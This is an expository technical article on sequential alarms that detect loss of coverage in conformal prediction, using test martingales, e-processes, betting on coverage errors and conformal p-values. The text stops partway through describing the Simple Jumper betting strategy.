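# Sequential alarms for loss of coverage in conformal prediction: e-processes and test martingales as drift detectors

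## Coverage guarantees, drift and testing by betting

Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a prediction set, which is a range of values or a list of labels that contains the true outcome with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any model, from linear regression to a neural network, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set it out in a 2005 book. Its uses have since spread widely. For example, *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiotherapy planning.

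The method does assume that new data resemble the data used to set the size of the prediction sets. This assumption often fails after a model is deployed. Patient populations change and sensors age, so sets that once contained the true outcome 90% of the time may come to contain it only 70% of the time, even though their size stays the same. A sequential alarm checks the data after every observation and gives a warning once the evidence of such a change is strong enough. One family of these alarms measures that evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

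### From scores to prediction sets

The version most people use is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the recipe:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an observation fits the model. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the absolute error.
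2. Compute the score for each of n held-out observations, the calibration sample.
3. Sort these n scores from small to large and take the k-th, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the nominal miscoverage rate. Call this score q.
4. For a new input, return every outcome whose score would be at most q.

For a forecast of hourly electricity demand with n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error in the calibration sample is 4 megawatts, every later interval runs from 4 megawatts below the forecast to 4 megawatts above it. With fewer than nine calibration observations, k would exceed n, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would include every possible value.

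Coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the true outcome, and conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α. The proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent.

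If the n calibration observations and the new one are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are too, because the score function came from separate data. Without ties, the new score's rank, counting from the smallest, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when this rank is at most k, which happens with probability k/(n + 1). We chose k large enough to make this probability at least 1 − α; in the electricity example it is 90/100. Ties can only increase it.

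This argument holds however accurate the model is. A bad model makes large errors, so q is large and the sets are wide, but they have the same coverage guarantee as a good model's sets.

The guarantee is an average over calibration samples, but an operator draws only one. For independent data with continuous scores, and (1 − α)(n + 1) a whole number, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of long-run coverage across calibration samples. It is a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1), mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so long-run coverage of 87% is not unusual even without drift. With n = 999, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point. This matters for alarms because an unlucky calibration sample and a modest real shift can produce the same pattern of errors.

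The guarantee also averages over test points. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, with coverage of 95%, and 20% are hard, with coverage of 70%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though coverage of the hard cases is well below 90%.

### What drift does to coverage

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Under concept shift, that relation changes. For a model that predicts the length of hospital stays, an influx of older patients is covariate shift, and a new treatment that shortens every stay by two days is concept shift. Real drift tends to involve more than one kind of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a flu season changes how common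 a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms.

Drift can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden change, all observations up to some time T follow one distribution, P₀, and all later observations follow another, P₁. In gradual drift, the distribution changes a little at a time, so no single date marks the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate an intermediate case, in which one class starts with 25% of observations and its share rises by ten percentage points after every 200 observations until it reaches 85%.

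Covariate shift alone can break coverage. If the share of hard cases in the earlier example grows from 20% to 50%, coverage drops to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, although the model has not become worse at any single case. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, using two groups of this kind, that the calibration sample contains too many easy cases for the new conditions, so the threshold q is too low. If the hard cases disappear instead, the input distribution also changes a good deal, but coverage rises to 95%. The sets are then wider than they need to be, which is not an emergency.

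Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same split with photographs. They tuned an image classifier's prediction sets to a miscoverage of 10% on clean pictures, added artificial fog at three strengths, and treated a 5-point loss of coverage as significant. Only the heaviest fog consistently caused a significant loss. The lighter fog was still clearly visible, so an alarm for any change in the images could correctly have gone off.

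An operator can sometimes correct for drift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the ratio between the new and old input densities is known, weighting the calibration scores by this ratio restores coverage of at least 1 − α. But the operator of a deployed model seldom knows the ratio, and often does not know that anything has shifted.

### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

The obvious way to detect a shift is to test for one regularly. Each month, the operator tests the null hypothesis that no shift has occurred, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the twelve tests in a year also use separate data, the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so the chance of at least one is 46%. Over five years, that chance rises to 95%.

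Pooling all the data so far at each look makes the tests overlap, which slows the inflation but does not stop it. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that for typical tests, such as the t-test, someone who keeps looking will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on simulated coin tosses with a permitted error rate of 10%. A standard confidence bound met that limit when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data came in, its error rate soon exceeded 10%, while a bound built on betting stayed within the limit.

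One can split the error budget among the looks. A common scheme gives the i-th look a share of 6/(π²i²), and these shares add up to 1. With a total budget of 5%, the twelfth monthly test must run at a level of about 0.02%, and later tests at less. The scheme is valid but wasteful, because it ignores the overlap between tests. In the coin-toss experiment, with looks every 25 observations, the betting bound was tighter than the corrected one at every sample size.

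### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

A gambler can test the null hypothesis that a coin is fair by betting on its tosses. She starts with 1 unit and, before each toss, stakes a fifth of what she has on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1, and no other way of choosing her stakes can raise that average. So if she ends up with 20 units, either something improbable has happened or the coin is biased.

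An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The gambler's factor on each toss is an e-value. In general, before observation X_t arrives, the bettor chooses a nonnegative payoff function S_t whose expected value under the null hypothesis, given everything so far, is 1. Her wealth starts at W_0 = 1 and follows

W_t = W_{t−1} × S_t(X_t).

This wealth is a test martingale. The bettor can use past data in any way to choose S_t, so she can learn as she goes. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) treats wealth as the measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, because the stated odds become less credible as the bettor makes more money at them.

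What makes wealth suitable for an alarm is an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To prove this, let τ be the first time wealth reaches 1/δ, and suppose the bettor then stops betting and keeps her money. Not betting is also a fair bet, so her expected wealth at any time t is still 1. Her wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/δ whenever τ ≤ t, so 1 ≥ (1/δ) × P(τ ≤ t), or P(τ ≤ t) ≤ δ. This holds for every t, and letting t go to infinity gives the result.

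With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. The operator can check after every observation, indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. It is usually a little lower because wealth moves in jumps and tends to overshoot the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues consider this gap minor in practice.

So far the null hypothesis was one distribution. The null hypotheses that matter for drift contain many. For example, "the data are exchangeable" covers every exchangeable distribution, and a test martingale has to be fair under all of them at once. This requirement can be too strict. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. A bet that pays a on heads and b on tails must satisfy both 0.4a + 0.6b ≤ 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b ≤ 1. Averaging the two conditions gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≤ 1, so the bet makes no money on average on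 a fair coin either. No single bettor can therefore collect reliable evidence that the coin is fair, even though a fair coin violates the null hypothesis.

An e-process avoids this problem. One bettor plays against the 0.4 hypothesis and another against the 0.6 hypothesis, on the same tosses, and the e-process is the lower of their two wealths. The first multiplies her money by 0.5/0.4 on heads and 0.5/0.6 on tails, and the second does the reverse. After 500 tosses with 250 heads, both hold about 27,000, so the minimum is also about 27,000. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the bettor who plays against it has a fair game and is unlikely to get rich. The minimum cannot exceed her wealth, so Ville's inequality applies to it with the same bound.

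The general definition is that an e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time under the null hypothesis, where a stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. Equivalently, for each distribution in the null hypothesis there is a test martingale that the e-process never exceeds. Every test martingale is an e-process, and the coin shows that the converse fails. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) contains a deeper case, a law of large numbers whose failure an explicit e-process can detect and no martingale or supermartingale can. (A supermartingale is the wealth of a bettor whose bets are fair or worse.)

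Exchangeability is one of the difficult hypotheses. Ramdas and colleagues report that a bettor who sees the raw data can never gain anything if the bets must be fair under every exchangeable distribution. They describe two solutions, which are to use an e-process of the kind just described or to let the bettor see less. Conformal p-values do the second by keeping only the rank of each new score among earlier ones.

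### Two standards for false alarms

The alarm time is τ, with τ = ∞ if the alarm never comes. The false-alarm probability, P(τ < ∞), is the chance that an alarm is ever raised when nothing has changed. Ville's inequality bounds this probability by δ. The average run length, E[τ], is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed, and the operator requires it to be at least some number γ.

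An alarm cannot have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average run length. If the false-alarm probability is at most δ < 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the alarm never sounds on unchanged data, so its average run length is infinite. An alarm with a finite average run length is therefore certain to sound falsely at some point. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, recommend controlling the false-alarm probability where a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and the average run length where an occasional one is tolerable. A hospital that has to withdraw and recalibrate a diagnostic model after each alarm would want to control the false-alarm probability. A team that only sends an engineer to check a dashboard can accept γ = 10,000, which on hourly data means about one false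 alarm every fourteen months.

Betting can also meet this standard. A new bettor with 1 unit of money enters at every time step, and the statistic is the total wealth of all who have entered. When nothing has changed, the expected total at the alarm time τ is at most the expected number of entrants, E[τ]. An alarm raised when the total reaches γ therefore has E[τ] ≥ γ. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) gave such statistics that name and worked out their theory.

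A long average run length does not rule out frequent early false alarms. An alarm that sounds at the first observation half the time, and otherwise at observation 2γ, has an average run length above γ but is useless. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also prove that, for their own procedures, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ. With γ = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations is at most 1%.

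False alarms must be weighed against the detection delay, τ − T, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. The delay depends on when the change occurs and on what happened before it, so theorists usually report a worst case. Shin and colleagues use two versions. The first is the largest expected delay over all change times, given that there was no false alarm before the change. The second is stricter because it also assumes the least favourable data before the change.

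### How fast wealth can grow

A short delay requires wealth that grows quickly after the change, and long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth. Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on heads gives the highest *expected* wealth, up 20% per toss, but the first tails leaves the gambler with nothing for good. If she stakes half her wealth each time, it shrinks by about 3% per toss over many tosses, even though the odds favour her. If she stakes one fifth, it grows by about 2% per toss. The expected logarithm determines these rates because the logarithms of successive factors add, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches the expected value.

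The best attainable value has a name. If P₀ and P₁ have densities p₀ and p₁, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₁ from P₀ is the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation,

D(P₁‖P₀) = E[log(p₁(X)/p₀(X))], with X drawn from P₁.

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. To see why it caps the growth of log wealth, take any payoff S that is fair under P₀. The product r = S × p₀ is then nonnegative and integrates to 1, so it is the density of some distribution R, and S = r/p₀. Every fair bet, in other words, is a likelihood ratio. Under P₁ its expected logarithm is

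E[log(r(X)/p₀(X))] = D(P₁‖P₀) − D(P₁‖R).

The last term is never negative, so the bettor does best with R = P₁, which earns D(P₁‖P₀) per observation. Ramdas and Wang prove that for independent, identically distributed data no e-process can beat this rate in the long run.

The delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the divergence, log(1/δ)/D(P₁‖P₀). For the 60% coin, the divergence is 0.0201, so with δ = 0.05 the delay is about 149 tosses. In simulations by Ramdas and Wang, a bettor who stopped at a wealth of 20, or gave up at 0.05, took 139 tosses on average. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses for the same target error rates, so continuous monitoring, done properly, does not have to require more data.

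By the same formula, small coverage failures take much longer to detect than large ones. If the rate of coverage errors rises from 10% to 20%, the divergence between the old and new error rates is 0.044 and the alarm needs about 67 observations. If the rate rises only to 12%, an increase one-fifth as large, the divergence is 0.0021 and the alarm needs about 1,400 observations, roughly twenty times as many.

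Any real alarm will do worse than these figures, which assume a bettor who knows the new error rate and starts betting at the moment of the change, with her wealth still at 1. The figures also depend on what she bets on. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing each observation to a score can lower the divergence but never raise it, and leaves it unchanged only when the score preserves the likelihood ratio. A record of coverage errors reduces each observation to a 1 or a 0.

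## Betting directly on coverage errors

An alarm can run on nothing more than a record of which prediction sets missed the true outcome. Let err_t be 1 if the t-th set misses the outcome and 0 if it contains the outcome. If sets with a nominal miscoverage rate of 10% begin to miss 20% of the time, a gambler who bets on ones at odds that are fair for a 10% rate makes money on average.

### The wealth process

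The bettor starts with W_0 = 1. Before each outcome arrives she picks a bet size λ_t between 0 and 1/α, and her wealth then follows

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(err_t − α)).

A miss multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ_t(1 − α), which is at least 1, and a hit multiplies it by 1 − λ_tα, which is at most 1. Reversing the sign to α − err_t would make wealth grow when the sets cover too often and shrink when coverage fails. The upper limit on λ_t keeps wealth from going negative, and at λ_t = 1/α a single hit reduces it to zero. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, describe this process for any quantity between 0 and 1. They pair it with the opposite bet, which for coverage errors would detect sets that are wider than necessary.

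The null hypothesis is that p_t, the probability of a miss at step t given everything observed before, is at most α at every step. Under this hypothesis, the expected factor at step t is 1 + λ_t(p_t − α), which is at most 1 because λ_t is not negative and p_t ≤ α, so expected wealth never rises. By Ville's inequality, an alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/δ has a false-alarm probability of at most δ. This holds even if the errors depend on one another and p_t varies without exceeding α, as long as the bettor fixes λ_t before observing err_t.

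*Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2026) proves that for a null hypothesis about conditional means, such as this one, every e-process has a product of linear bets that is at least as large on every possible sequence of data. So for any alarm that uses only the error record and respects the limit δ, there is an alarm built from bets of the form above that goes off no later, and the remaining task is to choose λ_t well.

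### Choosing the bet

As a likelihood ratio, the bet compares two biased coins. A bettor who expects misses at rate q instead of α should multiply her wealth by q/α after a miss and by (1 − q)/(1 − α) after a hit. She gets exactly these factors by setting

λ = (q − α)/(α(1 − α)).

As q increases from α to 1, λ increases from 0 to 1/α, so choosing a bet size λ is equivalent to choosing an alternative miss rate q.

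With α = 0.1, q = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, λ is about 1.11, so a miss doubles wealth and a hit multiplies it by 0.889. If the sets miss 20% of the time, log wealth grows on average by 0.2 × log 2 + 0.8 × log 0.889 = 0.0444 per observation, which gives the delay of about 67 observations calculated earlier. The delay varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 60 observations. Five misses in a row at the start would set off the alarm, since wealth would reach 2⁵ = 32, above the threshold of 1/δ = 20.

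If the bettor knows that the true miss rate is 15%, she bets on q = 0.15. Her log wealth then grows by an average of 0.0122 per observation, and she needs about 245 observations to raise an alarm. If she bets on q = 0.2 instead, growth falls to 0.0039 and she needs about 780. When the true miss rate is below 14.5%, betting on q = 0.2 makes her log wealth fall on average, so coverage could drop permanently from 90% to 86% and this alarm would probably never go off.

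Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses this likelihood ratio as a coverage monitor and tests it on a simulated robot. The robot drifts slightly as it moves, but the software that estimates its position, using a cloud of 500 weighted guesses, ignores the drift. At each step, the monitor projects the cloud onto a random direction, forms an interval that should contain the robot's true position 90% of the time, and updates the wealth according to whether it does. Each run lasted 500 steps, and an alarm was raised if the wealth reached 20. Out of 20 runs at each drift level, none raised an alarm at half the baseline drift, 3 did at the baseline, and 9 did at double the baseline. The median alarm came at about step 330 at the baseline and about step 143 at double.

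The monitor therefore raises alarms more often and sooner as the mismatch grows, but it missed the drift in more than half of the runs where drift was greatest. Valentin notes that random directions dilute the signal, and that a badly chosen alternative can delay or prevent detection. Zero alarms in 20 runs is weak evidence about false alarms, because it is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

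A bettor who does not know the new miss rate can hedge by dividing her starting unit equally among five separate accounts, one for each of the miss rates 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Her total wealth is an average of valid wealth processes, so it is valid too. If one of the rates is right, its account alone holds a fifth of what she would have had by betting everything on that rate, so hedging lowers her log wealth by at most log 5 ≈ 1.61, however long the monitoring lasts. She can also spread the money over a continuous range of rates, but the range has to stay above α. A bet on a lower rate would make money when coverage is better than promised, which the null hypothesis allows.

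The other option is to estimate the error rate from past errors. The bettor bets on the estimate and doesn't bet when it is below α. She can't safely use the raw frequency of errors, because if the first set misses, that frequency is 100%, so she bets everything on another miss and loses all her money at the next hit. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) does so by adding an imaginary earlier observation that counts as half a miss.

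Because the bettor has to learn the miss rate, her total growth falls short of the best possible by an amount that increases with the logarithm of time. If the true miss rate is p and she uses an estimate q̂, the shortfall at that step is about (q̂ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). After j observations the squared error of the estimate averages about p(1 − p)/j, so the expected shortfall is about 1/(2j). Summed over t steps, the shortfall is about ½ log t. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) derives a logarithmic shortfall in the same way for a related betting process, but gives it as log t, twice the value calculated here.

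The table shows roughly how many observations each strategy needs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column leaves out a constant that depends on the smoothing.

| True miss rate | Bet on the true rate | Bet on 20% | Five-way split | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 67 | 100 | 120 |
| 15% | 245 | 780 | 380 | 500 |
| 12% | 1,400 | never, on average | 2,200 | 3,400 |

The split does well here because the true rate is always one of the five rates it covers. If the true rate were 17%, the best assistant's money would grow only about 7% more slowly than that of a bettor who knew the rate. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* reports that learned bets and continuous mixtures gave similar results in one comparison, and that the learned bets were over 500 times faster to compute. Speed matters less for coverage errors, since updating five running products takes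 very little computation. A coarse split is therefore a sensible default. A late change takes longer to detect than the table suggests, because the bettor loses money before the change.

### Every step, or on average

The null hypothesis limits the miss probability at every step, but an operator may have promised only that the sets miss 10% of the time overall. Suppose hourly demand forecasts never miss during the twelve hours of night and miss 20% of the time by day. Starting from nightfall, the running average of the miss probabilities never exceeds 10%. A bettor who uses q = 0.2 by day and doesn't bet at night will set off the alarm after about 67 daytime hours, or less than six days. The alarm is correct, because the miss probability by day is twice the limit, even though the operator has kept the promise about the average.

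*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) makes a similar point about comparing two forecasters. Rejecting the hypothesis that the first forecaster is never better than the second shows only that the first was better at some step, and it may still be worse on average.

A constant bet size avoids the problem. Divide each factor 1 + λ(err_j − α) by its conditional expectation, 1 + λ(p_j − α). The product of these ratios is a test martingale, M_t, and

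W_t = M_t × (1 + λ(p_1 − α)) × … × (1 + λ(p_t − α)).

A product of nonnegative numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. If the average of p_1, …, p_t is at most α, the factors after M_t therefore multiply to at most 1, so W_t ≤ M_t. If the average meets this condition at every t, wealth is an e-process for the weaker null hypothesis, even though it may rise on average during some stretches. The same is true of a split among several constant bets. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* proves the equivalent result for exponential bets, and gives an example like the one above in which bets that vary over time break the guarantee. An operator who cares about average coverage should therefore use a constant bet or a split, although neither can exploit a daily pattern.

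### False alarms from an unlucky calibration sample

Whether a working conformal predictor satisfies the null hypothesis depends on what happens to its calibration sample. In online conformal prediction, each new score joins the sample once its outcome is known. If the data are exchangeable and a random number settles ties and rounding, the coverage errors are independent and each has probability exactly α, because the order of the earlier scores carries no information about the newest score's rank among them all. Wealth is then a test martingale and the alarm is valid. But after a shift, the sample gradually fills with new scores, the sets widen, and the miss rate returns towards α, so the evidence for an alarm has to accumulate before then.

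Many deployed systems calibrate once and keep the threshold, so their miss rate is a single draw from the Beta distribution introduced earlier. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the distribution for a threshold at any rank k, with parameters k and n + 1 − k for coverage. For n = 200 and α = 0.1, k is 181, so the miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 181. Its mean is just under 10% and its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. The miss rate exceeds 10% in about 47% of calibration samples and 12% in about one in six.

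The effect on error counts is large. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of hits on a test set follows a Beta-binomial distribution, as if a miss rate were drawn at random and each prediction then missed independently with that probability. In 1,000 predictions after calibration on 200 observations, the number of misses has a standard deviation of about 23, compared with 9.5 for independent errors at a known rate of 10%.

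The null hypothesis fails almost immediately. After m predictions with k misses, the probability that the next set misses is (20 + k)/(201 + m). Before any predictions this is 20/201, or 9.95%, consistent with the conformal guarantee. If the first set misses, it rises to 21/202, or 10.4%, already above α. After 20 misses in 100 predictions it is 13.3%. The probability rises without any drift because the misses are evidence that the calibration sample was probably an unlucky one.

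The damage depends on the bet. Suppose the calibration sample has produced a miss rate of 12%. A bettor who backs 12% reaches a wealth of 20 after about 1,400 observations on average, even without drift. A bettor who backs 20% loses money when the miss rate is 12% and usually raises no alarm, but her false-alarm probability across calibration samples is still roughly 10%, twice the permitted 5%. If a bettor learns the miss rate as she goes, she is certain to raise an alarm eventually whenever that rate is above 10%, so her false-alarm probability is at least 47%. The strategies that are best at finding small losses of coverage are therefore the most affected by calibration noise. These figures are calculated from the Beta distribution, not measured in experiments.

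More calibration data delays false alarms but doesn't make them rarer. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) puts the chance of a miss rate above 10% at 48% for n = 500, and that chance approaches one half as n grows. But the excess over 10% shrinks. A miss rate one standard deviation too high exceeds α by about √(α(1 − α)/n), so log wealth can grow by about 1/(2n) per observation. A bettor who knows the miss rate then needs about 2n × log(1/δ) observations, or 6n for δ = 0.05. With n = 5,000 that is 30,000 predictions, so an alarm that runs for only a few hundred is nearly unaffected.

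All of this assumes that the calibration scores are independent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the Beta distribution need not hold when the scores are dependent. Successive scores from a sensor are often similar, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 independent scores, and the miss rate will typically vary more than the Beta distribution implies.

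Hultberg and colleagues offer a way to make the null hypothesis true by enlarging the prediction sets until the miss rate on the calibration data is at most α − γ_n, where γ_n is a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true miss rate then stays at or below α for every sample size n simultaneously. The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), and they prove that with any margin that shrinks faster, the true miss rate is certain to exceed α at some sample size. For α = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the sets may miss at most 6.6% of the calibration data. If the operator calibrates only once, an existing correction for a single sample size allows 7.6%.

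An alarm on top of such sets has a false-alarm probability of at most ρ + δ, but the sets are wider and the alarm is less sensitive. If the miss rate starts at 6.6%, it can rise by half, to about 10%, before the bettor can expect to gain. Coverage is still at least 90% throughout that rise, so whether the lower sensitivity matters depends on what the operator promised. The sets' coverage guarantee requires independent data from one distribution, or a known ratio between the old and new distributions, so an alarm is still needed. A tolerance margin in the null hypothesis has a similar effect without widening the sets, and an exact correction also exists for a fixed calibration sample.

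Another solution is to stop treating α as the known miss rate and to test only whether the miss rate has changed. With a fixed threshold and independent data, errors before any drift are independent and occur at a constant, unknown rate. A conformal test martingale can bet against that hypothesis without knowing the rate. In *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, Vovk (2021) simulated 10,000 ones and zeros in which the probability of a one rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. A bettor who knew both rates and when the change happened, and who bet only against a constant rate of 0.1, would expect to finish with about 10⁶⁷⁶ times the starting capital. Vovk's best conformal test martingale had the same knowledge but bet against every possible constant rate, and it reached about 10²⁵⁶. Its growth slows because 0.4 gradually becomes "the new normal". A strategy without this knowledge,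 which moves a little capital at each step into a grid of different bets, reached about 10¹⁹⁵.

The change is so large and the record so long that every version passes any reasonable threshold. Early changes are harder to detect. If the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20% after N observations, the expected log wealth against the hypothesis of a constant rate cannot exceed 0.037 × N, because a constant rate of 20% fits everything except the first N observations. An alarm at a wealth of 20 needs log wealth of 3.00, so a doubling within the first 80 or so predictions will probably go undetected however long the operator waits. The alarm that takes α as known has no such limit.

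### What the error record leaves out

Changes in coverage can cancel across groups. In the earlier population of 80% easy and 20% hard cases, suppose a shift raises coverage of the easy cases from 95% to 100% and lowers coverage of the hard ones from 70% to 50%. Average coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, as before. If the cases arrive in random order, errors still occur independently, each with probability 10%, so the record of errors has the same distribution as before the shift. No alarm that uses only this record can detect the change, whatever its bets and however long it runs.

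Valentin calls one version of this the worst failure mode for safety. A model may be too confident where it reports low uncertainty and too cautious where it reports high uncertainty, yet look well calibrated overall. Valentin proposes sorting predictions into bins by their reported uncertainty and checking each bin separately. For an alarm, this means running a separate wealth process for each bin and using their average as the alarm statistic. With five bins, averaging lowers log wealth by at most log 5 relative to the best bin's process, as it did for the five assistants, but each process also receives only a fifth of the data. The null hypothesis also changes, to a miss rate of at most α in every bin, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee. In the example, the hard cases would set off a binned alarm before any shift, because their miss rate was 30% from the start. The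 operator would first have to calibrate each group separately or give each its own limit.

Other shifts change the size of coverage errors but not their frequency. If demand used to fall outside the prediction interval by 1 megawatt and now falls outside it by 50, just as often as before, the record of coverage errors stays the same. The record also doesn't reflect any change inside the prediction set, such as forecast errors growing from 1 megawatt to 3.5 when the threshold is 4.

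Even when coverage falls, the record of misses contains only part of the evidence. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation rises by 28%, which raises the miss rate from 10% to 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.074 for the forecast errors and 0.044 for the record of misses. A bettor who knew both error distributions and could bet on the size of each error would need about 40 observations instead of 67.

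## Betting on conformal ranks with a growing reference sample

The record of coverage errors omits the size of each score. An older kind of alarm keeps part of that information by betting on the rank of each new score among all scores so far. Its null hypothesis is exchangeability, so it needs neither α nor a calibrated threshold. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) introduced the method in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*.

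### Conformal p-values

Let s_t be the nonconformity score of the t-th observation and U_t a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The conformal p-value is

p_t = (number of scores among s_1, …, s_t above s_t + U_t × number equal to s_t) / t.

The symbol p_t now stands for this p-value, not for the probability of a miss. Suppose the first four errors of a demand forecast are 2.1, 0.4, 3.0 and 1.2 megawatts and the fifth is 2.5. One score is above 2.5 and only the fifth score equals it, so p_5 = (1 + U_5)/5, a random point between 0.2 and 0.4. A small p-value means the new score is large compared with the earlier ones. Some papers count the smaller scores instead, which turns p into 1 − p.

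In online conformal prediction with randomized boundaries, the prediction set misses the outcome exactly when p_t ≤ α. The p-values therefore identify every coverage error, and they also indicate how extreme each score was.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When there are no ties, this can be proved by counting. All t! orderings of the first t scores are equally likely. Each score is ranked when it arrives, counting from the largest. The first rank must be 1, the second can be 1 or 2, and the last can be anything from 1 to t, so there are 1 × 2 × … × t = t! possible lists of ranks. Each list matches exactly one ordering, because inserting the scores one at a time at the listed ranks rebuilds that ordering. Every list therefore has probability 1/t! = 1 × 1/2 × … × 1/t, so the ranks are independent and each is uniform over its range. The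 random number then spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width 1/t, so p_t is uniform.

A second argument also covers tied scores and scores that the operator recomputes after every observation. Given the unordered collection of the first t observations and everything that comes after them, each member of the collection is equally likely to have arrived last, so p_t is conditionally uniform. Later p-values depend only on the collection, the later observations and fresh random numbers, so they are independent of p_t.

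This argument requires a score function that does not depend on the order of the observations, and software can break that condition by accident. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) scored images of handwritten digits by their distances to other images, using a distance that could change when the two images were swapped. Efficient code for such scores tends to rely on the distance being symmetric, and the p-values lose their guarantee if it is not. Vovk fixed this by averaging the distances in the two directions.

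### From p-values to wealth

Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a betting function f_t, a nonnegative function on the interval from 0 to 1 with an area of 1 under its curve. She may use all earlier p-values to choose it. Her wealth is

W_t = f_1(p_1) × f_2(p_2) × … × f_t(p_t).

Because p_t is uniform and independent of the past, the expected value of f_t(p_t) is the area under f_t, which is 1. Wealth is therefore a test martingale, known as a conformal test martingale, and an alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/δ has a false-alarm probability of at most δ.

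The bet on coverage errors with an alternative miss rate q is the special case whose betting function equals q/α for p-values up to α and (1 − q)/(1 − α) above. Other functions can also increase the bettor's wealth when p-values are unevenly distributed within either region. If the p-values after a change have density ρ, then ρ itself is the betting function with the highest expected log growth, for the same reason that the likelihood ratio is the best bet in a simple test. The bettor does not know ρ, and the main betting strategies differ in how they estimate it.

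**The power bet** is f(p) = εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 it equals 1/(2√p), which is above 1 when p is below 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, and a p-value near 1 roughly halves it. This bet detects a run of unusually large scores, such as growing forecast errors.

**The mixture over powers** divides the starting money evenly among all values of ε between 0 and 1, hedging over ε as the split bets hedged over miss rates. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) instead averages the power functions anew at every step, which gives one fixed betting function that does not learn from earlier p-values. Both versions make money only when small p-values are common.

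**The Simple Jumper**, which Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) describe in *Retrain or not retrain*, can also profit from large p-values. It uses three accounts, labelled −1, 0 and 1, and a jump rate J of 0.01:

1. Put a third of the starting money in each account.
2. Before each p-value, take a fraction J of the money in every account and share the total equally among the three.
3. When p_t arrives, multiply the money in account ε by 1 + ε(p_t − 0.5).
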